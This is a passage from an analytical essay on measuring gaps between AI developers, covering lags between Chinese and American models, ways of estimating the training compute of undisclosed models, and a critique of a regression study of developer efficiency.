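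UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two institutes did not give the lag in months, and they based their overall cybersecurity score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone. The assessment refutes a general claim that China had caught up, but Kimi K3 may have been only weeks behind in other subjects.

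Two later headline figures are not measured lags. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a score gap on the benchmark LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Converting that gap to months would require the date when an American model first scored 81.1. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, forecasts that the lag could be up to nine months if Chinese companies lose access to chips and to distillation (training on a rival's outputs).

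### What a shrinking lag supports

Lags and slopes are connected. If Alder improves steadily by 15 points a year and Birch by 18, Birch covers in one month what took Alder 1.2 months:

monthly change in lag = 1 − (Birch's slope / Alder's slope)

The lag therefore shrinks by 0.2 months every month, or 2.4 months a year. A constant lag, however long, means the two developers are improving equally fast.

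This formula uses the slope Alder had when it passed through Birch's present scores, and that slope may be out of date. Suppose Alder took a year to go from 130 to 140 and then sped up to 20 points a year. Birch reaches 130 fourteen months after Alder did, and takes eight months to get to 140. Over those eight months, the lag falls from 14 months to 10, but Alder goes from 143.3 to 156.7, so the gap in scores grows from 13.3 points to 16.7. Anyone who reports a shrinking lag should also report the gap in scores.

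Small changes in a lag are rarely meaningful. If each model's score has an independent error of 2 points, the gap between two models has an error of 2.8 points. If scores rise 15 points a year, that is an error of 2.3 months, which is larger than many of the changes reported in the news.

Even a real reduction in the lag may not last. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, about five weeks after o1 had exceeded R1's score, and in the analyst's table DeepSeek's lag fell from 11.9 months to 1.8 within weeks. That drop came from the one-off gain of adopting reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3.2 was at least seven and a half months behind when it appeared that December, whereas extrapolating from the January drop would have put DeepSeek ahead almost at once.

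A follower can also shorten its lag by buying more compute. In the equation from the start of this comparison, ten times the compute adds 10 points, so a follower that buys that much gains eight months on a frontier rising 15 points a year, without improving its methods. The lag also shrinks by three months if the follower cuts its wait between training and release from four months to one, or if the leader holds its models back three months longer.

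Amodei's argument about slowing down depends on how long a leader could stop before the follower drew level, which none of these numbers measures. That time is the gap divided by the follower's rate of improvement. With a gap of 5 points, a follower improving by 10 points a year would catch up in six months, and one improving by 20 would catch up in three. If the follower has been relying on methods copied from the leader, it would probably slow down once the leader stopped producing new ones, so the leader could pause for longer.

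## Estimating the compute behind undisclosed models

Measuring training efficiency, unlike measuring slopes and lags, requires knowing how much compute went into a model. Most leading developers don't publish that figure, but outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and training data, the chips used to train it, its price and speed, or its benchmark scores.

### Counting operations and chips

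A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each training token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. That gives the usual formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 7.9 × 10²⁴.

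Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives a training compute estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which matches the estimate from all the parameters. If the paper did count them all, it made DeepSeek look 18 times less efficient on this model than it was.

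When a developer hasn't disclosed a model's size, the chips may be easier to find out about:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 percent for large runs, but prefers to count operations where it can because utilisation is usually a guess. Peak speed is also easy to get wrong, since a chip does more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers.

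Analysts who don't know the chip count can estimate compute from the cost of training. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would cover 15 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so 40 percent utilisation gives a total of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

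A wrong guess about utilisation makes the efficiency estimate wrong too. If an analyst assumes 40 percent for both Alder and Birch but Birch's engineers reach 50, Birch did 25 percent more operations than the analyst thinks, and its training methods seem 25 percent better than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a related double count. A company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60 percent to 40 because the larger cluster is harder to run, and its engineers bring it back to 60. Crediting the company with all the new chips and also with a 1.5-fold gain in methods counts the engineers' work twice.

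### Guessing from price and speed

A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a larger model costs more to run. It is also slower on the same hardware, because the chips have to read more parameters from memory. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* reports that Epoch AI has used running cost and speed to approximate model size.

OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, its large model of February 2025. Those prices are 15 and 10 times what it charged for GPT-4o, and Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks they probably reflect the model's size. They may also reflect a different profit margin.

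Even an exact parameter count wouldn't determine a model's training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. If GPT-4.5 has ten times as many active parameters as GPT-4o, it used ten times the compute if it trained on the same number of tokens, or a hundred times if it trained on ten times as many. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 could have used about 4 × 10²⁶ or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

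### Why benchmark scores can't supply the compute

When it has no other evidence, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, withholding those figures, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

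That is good enough for deciding whether a model probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, which was Epoch's purpose. But it is useless for measuring efficiency. In the equation from the start of this comparison, a score depends on compute × efficiency. The curve shows how much compute a model of ordinary efficiency would need for that score, so what comes out is

estimated compute = true compute × efficiency

Dividing the same quantity by this estimate to get efficiency always gives 1. In the first table of this comparison, Birch scored 136 with 10²⁵ FLOP and an efficiency of 4. Working backwards from 136 gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Birch's whole advantage disappears into the compute column. (With one set of benchmarks for estimating compute and another for measuring efficiency, the answer won't be exactly 1, but the bias towards 1 remains.)

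Epoch AI's method for estimating compute from benchmark scores gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 10²⁴. Some of that error is noise, but the method would also overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, and its database marks them so that users can exclude them.

Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models because these models get part of their score from extra computation while answering. That rules out most leading models since late 2024.

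### How errors carry through

The efficiency multiplier, also called the compute factor, is how many times more compute a reference developer would need to reach the same score. Overestimating a developer's compute tenfold makes its compute factor a tenth of its true value. Errors in the score matter much less. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a 2-point error changes the compute factor by a factor of 10⁰·², or about 1.6.

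A comparison of two developers contains both of their errors. Epoch labels each record in its database by how far off it may be, and Epoch AI treats these limits as 90 percent intervals. The last column below assumes that the two errors are independent:

| Label | One model's compute, within a factor of | Ratio of two models' compute, within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 4.7 |
| Likely | 10 | 26 |
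| Speculative | 31 | about 130 |

If both compute estimates are "Likely", Alder's compute factor must be about 26 times Birch's before an analyst can be reasonably sure that Alder is more efficient. An error that affects both developers equally, such as assuming the same wrong utilisation for each, cancels out.

### Three figures for GPT-4.5

Published estimates can be far apart, as with GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, in the data for their regression of scores on compute. That is about eight times the largest figure Epoch AI had published for any model by September 2025, which was 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on unofficial estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, the only source they knew of. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain and repeat their analysis without them.

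Epoch AI has published two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. In a 2025 list, it gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. For a study of OpenAI's spending, it used evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, those ranges give 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.6 × 10²⁶.

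| Basis | Estimated compute, FLOP | GPT-4.5's compute factor, relative to the middle row |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores (Epoch AI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Chips and time (ranges from Epoch AI) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Unofficial estimate (Mertens and colleagues) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1/15 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 60. The cluster figure is the most credible, because the top row has the circularity problem and the bottom row is hard to reconcile with the number of chips OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total capacity was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily and all of it ran throughout 2024 at 40 percent utilisation, it would have done about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, including those that served ChatGPT's users. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly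 double that total, but by the bottom row's estimate, GPT-4.5 would still have used most of the company's computing for the year.

If GPT-4.5 is a mixture of experts, its high compute estimate may come from counting all its parameters, as with DeepSeek-V3. Mertens and colleagues find that GPT-4.5 is less efficient than OpenAI's other models of the time, but an overestimate of its compute would produce that result even if GPT-4.5 were no less efficient.

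### What the final run leaves out

Most of these estimates cover only the final training run, the one that produced the released model, and some cover only its pre-training. In the next example, Alder and Birch release models with the same score, and Birch trained its model partly on the outputs of a larger one. The amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP and add up from row to row:

| Compute counted | Alder | Birch | More efficient |
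|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 | 5 | Birch, by a factor of 2 |
| + post-training | 11 | 10 | Birch, by a factor of 1.1 |
| + experiments and failed runs | 41 | 20 | Birch, by a factor of 2 |
| + training of the larger model | 41 | 60 | Alder, by a factor of 1.5 |

Post-training compute used to be small enough to ignore. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until reasoning models arrived in September 2024. It cites an estimate that developers could then increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would catch up with pre-training in eight months, so Epoch didn't expect the rate to last much more than a year. Once the two are equal, an estimate that leaves out post-training makes a developer look twice as efficient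 as it is.

The new methods also reduced how much pre-training a developer needed. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. Epoch thinks this is why GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute. OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training, but that would have taken time and experiments it couldn't spare while Anthropic was ahead in programming.

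An estimate of GPT-5's compute based on its name would have been badly wrong. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pre-training compute needed to continue that pattern at 10²⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI became much more efficient between GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025 if only final training runs are counted. When experiments are included, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

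Experiments and failed runs are usually the largest omission from compute estimates. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips, training time and hourly price imply a training cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The geometric mean of those two figures is about $400 million, or 8 percent of the estimated $5 billion OpenAI spent on research. The $5 billion is approximate because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its research costs over several years. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs, and Epoch AI says the same pattern appears at other companies.

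Leaving experiments out of a compute estimate favors a developer that tries many methods and uses only the best one in its final run. It also hides how much compute a developer saves by copying another's method. If Birch reads about Alder's method and uses it without repeating the experiments, their final runs look equally efficient, although Birch reached the result with far less compute overall.

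One way around this is to compare companies' total compute. Outsiders know these totals better than they know any single run, partly because power supplies and data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI gives the following figures for December 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 |
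| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606 to 1,638 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551 to 700 |

Every interval stays within a factor of about 1.6 of its estimate. But the totals include the chips that serve customers, which made up about half of OpenAI's chips in 2025. If Anthropic used a larger share of its chips for research than OpenAI did, it could have matched OpenAI's research compute with a smaller total.

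Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, is harder to account for. A model with 500 billion active parameters can write a trillion tokens using about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. But training that model also took compute, and Epoch AI asks whether the total for a smaller model trained on its data should include this. Counting all of it toward one small model seems excessive if the larger model also serves customers or writes data for ten others, but leaving it out makes the small model's training methods look more efficient than they are.

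Distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger one, has the same problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year. This claim rests more on argument than on measurement, and the paper's author admits to having no experience of training language models.

If a small model is trained to imitate a stronger one from the same developer, leaving the stronger model out of the compute estimate makes the small model look efficient, even though the developer used compute to train both. If the stronger model belongs to a rival, the low estimate correctly describes the compute the developer used, but it is a poor guide to what the developer could do without the rival. A company already ahead has no stronger rival model to imitate.

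Epoch AI's database rule counts a base model's compute but doesn't mention the compute of a model that supplied training data. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of progress in training methods, but they note that public information often doesn't reveal which models are distilled.

### When the answer depends on which estimates are admitted

In December 2025, one analyst used Epoch's compute figures and the Intelligence Index to measure "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls. For each of 13 scores, from 5 to 65, the analyst listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The analyst then fitted a line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates to estimate the yearly rate of decline.

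The analyst ran this with three sets of compute estimates. The table shows how many times less compute a given score required after a year:

| Estimates admitted | Median of the scores | Average, with the analyst's weights | Average, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 13 | 47 | 20 |
| Confident and Likely | 16 | 57 | 30 |
| All, including Speculative | 70 | 55 | 34,000 |

The averages are of the logarithms. The 34,000 comes largely from Grok 4, the first model in the data to score 50, which had used an enormous amount of compute. Less than a month later, another model reached the same score with far less, and the fitted line extrapolated that drop to a full year. The weighted average barely changes because the analyst gave no weight to scores of 50 and above.

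In the less extreme case of a score of 10, the yearly reduction is 1.15-fold with only Confident estimates and 70-fold when Likely ones are included, because GPT-4 then becomes the starting point.

A critic objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving the results, since their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but pointed out that the drop in the average was still large for two models. Both agreed that missing models were a problem. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's score first, probably with less compute, but it wasn't in the data because it had no compute estimate.

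The method is also biased toward underestimates of compute. It looks for the model with the least compute at each score, so a mistakenly low estimate sets a record, while a mistakenly high one usually drops out. In an early version, wrong entries for two small models produced a reduction of about 200-fold a year. The analyst's overall estimate was a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

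Differences between developers can also look like progress over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same score band with about a fourteenth of the compute, according to Epoch's figures. Methods did not improve that much in a week, so either Anthropic was already more efficient than xAI or one of the compute estimates is wrong.

### The closed models of 2026

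Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's trend implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027. There is little public evidence about the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days, but gives no source for the duration. If these were Nvidia's GB200 chips, which each peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, Astra used between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 30 to 50 percent utilisation. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion isn't an independent check, because it multiplies the same chip count and duration by an hourly price.

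There are only guesses for Anthropic. One commentator on model scaling puts Claude Mythos 5, and possibly GPT-5.5, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Another suggests, based on the memory of the chips Mythos probably runs on, that it has about 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active. These guesses put the compute for Astra and Mythos 5 within about a factor of two of each other, a difference far smaller than the likely error in either figure.

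## Regressing scores on compute, date and developer

With scores, release dates and compute estimates for enough models, an analyst can fit a single regression equation to the data from every developer. The equation has a term for compute, a term for the date and a term for each developer. The developer's term, called the developer effect, is the part of its scores that compute and date don't account for. Mertens and colleagues fitted such an equation to 809 models to find out whether leading developers have a "secret sauce", and concluded that they do. The evidence for this is fair across the whole field but very thin for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

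### The equation

The form of the equation comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. They boiled the models' benchmark scores down to a few measures of capability, the first of which covered nearly 80 percent of the variation. Within each family, that measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from their compute, so Ruan and colleagues gave each one its own line:

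capability = slope of the family × log₁₀ compute + intercept of the family

They also asked how much compute a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match a given model. Dividing that amount by the compute the given model actually used gives its compute factor relative to Llama 2.

Mertens and colleagues simplified this by using one benchmark at a time and giving every developer the same slope. The models they studied date from October 2022 to March 2025, and 122 of them come from ten main developers. Most are open-weight models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a site that ran the same tests on thousands of downloadable models. They left out reasoning models because the data don't include the compute these models use while answering.

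Their main benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They correct each score *y* for guessing and convert it to log-odds, ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), which is 0 for a score of 50 percent and about 1.7 for 85. The fitted equation is

log-odds = −21.10 + 0.789 × log₁₀ compute + period effect + developer effect + model residual

The compute coefficient is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50 to 69 percent. The period effect is the same for every developer and covers progress since the first of three periods, which ended in September 2023. The developer effect is relative to a group of small developers. The residual is the part of an individual model's result that the other terms don't explain.

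For GPT-4.5, using the contested estimate of 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP for its compute, the terms are:

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −21.10 |
| Compute (0.789 × 27.6) | +21.78 |
| Period (July 2024 to March 2025) | +0.69 |
| Developer (OpenAI) | +0.80 |
| Model residual | −0.47 |
| Total (a score of 84.6%) | 1.70 |

Any of these effects can be turned into a compute factor. Adding 0.789 to the log-odds does the same as multiplying compute by ten, so

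compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

For GPT-4.5, the period effect is a factor of 7.5 and OpenAI's developer effect is a factor of about 10. The residual is a factor of 0.25, meaning that GPT-4.5 got about a quarter as much from its compute as the equation predicts for an OpenAI model. Multiplying the three factors gives GPT-4.5 an efficiency about 20 times that of a typical small developer's model from early 2023.

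### Compute's share of the frontier

Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance. They add up the terms for the best model of a period and calculate compute's share of the total, which is 77 percent for Llama 2 70B in the first period and 88 percent for GPT-4.5 in the last.

These shares depend on the amount of compute one starts counting from, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if one starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is tiny for a language model. Starting at 10²³ FLOP would give 34 and 78 percent instead.

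The difference between GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B doesn't depend on the starting point. GPT-4.5 is 2.5 higher in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the residual subtracted 1.3. With the same coefficients but the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute based on OpenAI's chips, compute would contribute 2.0 of the 2.5. That is still by far the largest part, but it leaves room for better methods to have mattered too.

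Across all 809 models, compute explains much less of the variation in scores than it does at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much each factor improves the fit over every possible order of adding the factors. Compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation, the developer for 14 percent and the period for about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. Compute dominates at the frontier because the top models' compute grew about 5,000-fold, more than any difference in methods could match.

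The unexplained 47 percent complicates ranking developers. Among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile of the residuals use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after controlling for developer and date. The gap between two models from the same company is often larger than the gap between two companies' averages.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The study's developer factors run from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. Mertens and colleagues publish a standard error with each effect, so one can work out a 95 percent interval by going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting both ends. The intervals below hold the compute coefficient at 0.789:

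| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37 to 99 |

OpenAI might be five times less efficient than a small developer or 550 times more. The same goes, roughly, for Anthropic and xAI. The study therefore can't show that any of the three has a secret sauce, let alone which has the best one. (It doesn't show that they lack one either.)

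Microsoft's 61 looks far more solid, and the full sample makes Microsoft about 5.8 times as efficient as OpenAI. But Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to the 61 larger models from the main developers, and there the order reverses. The compute coefficient in that sample is 0.467, so the conversion uses 0.467 instead of 0.789:

| Efficiency relative to OpenAI | All 809 models | 61 larger models |
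|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| xAI | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Google | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Meta | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Microsoft goes from nearly six times as efficient as OpenAI to less than a third as efficient. Its best-known models in those years were the small Phi models, which Ruan and colleagues describe as trained on synthetic data. If larger models generated that data, Microsoft's total doesn't include the compute behind those larger models. A company can be good at making small models this way without an advantage in large ones.

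Nvidia has the highest effect in the full sample but the lowest of the main developers in the sample of larger models. There, it is the only main developer without a coefficient, so it must be the baseline against which the regression measures the others. The other nine exceed it by factors from 22,000 (Meta) to about a million (xAI). No difference in training methods is that large. The most likely cause is one or two unusual Nvidia models, whose effect the conversion magnifies because it uses a small divisor (0.467).

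### Few models and misleading standard errors

Mertens and colleagues normally require a main developer to have more than three models in the data and at least one score above 30 percent. They make an exception for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because these companies' models are well known and perform well. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 percent, well above the 30 percent threshold, so OpenAI seems to have had three models or fewer in the data.

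Three models give a poor estimate of a developer's average. If the residuals roughly follow a bell curve, the 41-fold gap implies that a typical model differs from its developer's average by a factor of about 4. The average of three models would then be uncertain by a factor of about 5 in either direction, even with perfect compute figures.

The published standard errors mostly leave out how much a developer's models scatter around the equation's predictions. Mertens and colleagues cluster the standard errors by developer, a standard way to allow for errors that one developer's models share. The clustering formula adds up the errors within each developer before squaring them. But when a regression gives a developer its own effect, that developer's residuals always add up to zero. Suppose a developer has two models, one 1 unit above the equation's prediction and one 1 unit below. In calculating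 the standard error of that developer's effect, an ordinary formula would count 1² + 1² = 2 units of squared error, but the clustered formula counts (1 − 1)² = 0.

What remains is mostly error from the other terms in the equation, especially the compute coefficient, which has a standard error of 0.192. The further a developer's typical compute is from that of the small developers, the more this error adds to the standard error of its effect. OpenAI's standard error is 3.6 times 0.192, which is about right if its models used about 10³·⁶, or 4,000, times as much compute as a small developer's. Nvidia's and Microsoft's standard errors are only 0.070 and 0.086, probably because many of their models are close in size to the small developers' and not because the study measured their efficiency well.

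OpenAI's effect depends on the compute coefficient. If the true coefficient were 0.689 instead of 0.789, compute would explain less of OpenAI's high scores, so OpenAI's effect would rise to about 1.17 and its compute factor to about 50. With a coefficient of 0.889, the factor would be about 3. The interval from 0.2 to 550 holds the coefficient fixed, so its upper end is too low. As the coefficient varies across its own 95 percent interval, the factor ranges from about 0.3 to more than 100,000.

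The 809 models are not all separate training runs, because 770 of the leaderboard entries derive from only 211 base models. When someone fine-tunes another company's base model, the entry is assigned the base model's compute, so the small developers in the reference group probably owe many of their scores to the large companies they are compared with.

### Removing the unofficial estimates

When Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's compute estimates, they lose 16 models. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute still contributes the most to the gain since Llama 2 70B, adding 1.5 in log-odds.

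This is a sensible check on the conclusion about the whole field, but it can't support the effects for OpenAI and Anthropic, because those depend on the models it removes.

The paper's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, which this check relies on, seems to include inactive parameters. If only active parameters are counted and the coefficients stay the same, compute's contribution drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and would explain only about a quarter of the 1.8 log-odds gap between the two models' scores. The four contributions in the published breakdown (1.5, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.7) also add up to 1.2, which matches neither the actual gap of 1.8 nor the printed total of 2.5. The printed total is correct for the comparison with GPT-4.5, so it was probably left over from there.

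### One slope for every developer

Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own slope. The later study's single slope is a strong assumption, because it makes the efficiency ratio between two developers the same at every scale. Suppose Alder gains 1 unit of log-odds from ten times the compute and Birch gains 0.5, and that their models score the same at 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, Birch scores 1 unit higher than it did at 10²⁴. Alder needs only 10²⁵ FLOP to match that, so Alder is ten times as efficient. At 10²² FLOP, Birch scores 1 unit lower than it did at 10²⁴, and Alder would need 10²³ FLOP to match that, so Birch is ten times as efficient. A regression with one slope would give a single factor between these two, which would depend on the sizes of the models each developer released.

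The study's results suggest that slopes differ. Among the main developers, the compute coefficient is 1.096 for the smaller models and 0.467 for the larger ones. The difference is about 2.4 times its standard error if one treats the two samples as independent.

Mertens and colleagues tried two other S-shaped curves in place of the logistic and got very similar results. They also let the compute coefficient change between periods. It rose from 0.642 in the first period to 0.802 in the last, but the increase of 0.160 has a standard error of 0.193, so they report no significant change. However, the test is weak and could easily miss an increase of that size. If real, the increase would make the newer methods worth about four times as much at 10²⁶ FLOP as at 10²³, which would matter a great deal when comparing a large developer with a small one.

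Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) give good reason to expect something like this. They trained small models to compare the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as newer ways of encoding word order, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale, and together reduced it less than tenfold.

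They then extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, two changes whose benefit grows with compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, and they warn that the totals are sensitive to the LSTM's measured slope.

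The most troubling problem for comparing developers is that the measured rate of progress can depend on the reference design. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with the same design and more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. So if Alder and Birch used identical methods but Alder's compute grew faster, Alder's methods would seem to improve faster when measured against an old design.

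The ten main developers in the regression probably all used transformers, so the LSTM result doesn't directly distort their ranking. But some may have used other methods that help only at large scale. In that case, a compute factor is of little use without the amount of compute at which it holds.

### Developers choose their compute

Companies try out methods in small runs and use the most compute on the one that works best. Large models therefore have better methods as well as more compute. A regression assumes that compute was assigned without regard to how well each model would turn out, so it attributes some of the benefit of the methods to compute.

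Suppose ten times the compute truly raises a score by 0.6, but Alder always gives that extra compute to models whose better training methods add another 0.2. A line fitted to Alder's models then rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the analyst attributes all of it to compute. Across the whole regression, this would overstate compute's contribution at the frontier and lower the estimated effects of developers that use a lot of it.

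Developer effects remove the part of this problem that comes from constant differences between developers. If OpenAI is better than a small developer by the same amount in every model, and also buys more compute, its developer effect absorbs the advantage, which then doesn't bias the compute coefficient. The coefficient can still be biased if compute and methods are linked among one developer's own models.

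Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that a correlation between compute and efficiency also affected an earlier estimate of progress across the field. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024 that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. According to Whitfill, allowing for the correlation might cut this figure by about a factor of ten. Nobody has published a similar correction for the developer effects.

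### The best models instead of the average

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses much of the same leaderboard data, but instead estimates how high a model can score after good post-training, given the compute that went into its base model. The estimate is a curve that 98 percent of models with that compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 56 percent on MMLU-Pro.

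They collected about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models. To see whether the curve moves over time, they fitted it to one period and measured the share of models in the next period that scored above it. If nothing had changed, that share should be about 2 percent. On MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, it was within 2 percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, too many newer models scored above the curve, so the scores developers could get from the same compute were still rising.

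Timing explains most of the apparent contradiction between the stable curve for MMLU-Pro and the 7.5-fold shared progress in the regression. The period effects are 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for July 2024 to March 2025, so all the shared progress came before the second period and none between the second and third. Zhang and colleagues' first period runs to June 2024, and their later ones cover only the nine months after that. Both analyses find that methods for MMLU-Pro hardly improved in those nine months. Among the main developers alone, the regression estimate of shared progress is only 2.2-fold over the whole span, which can't be distinguished from no progress.

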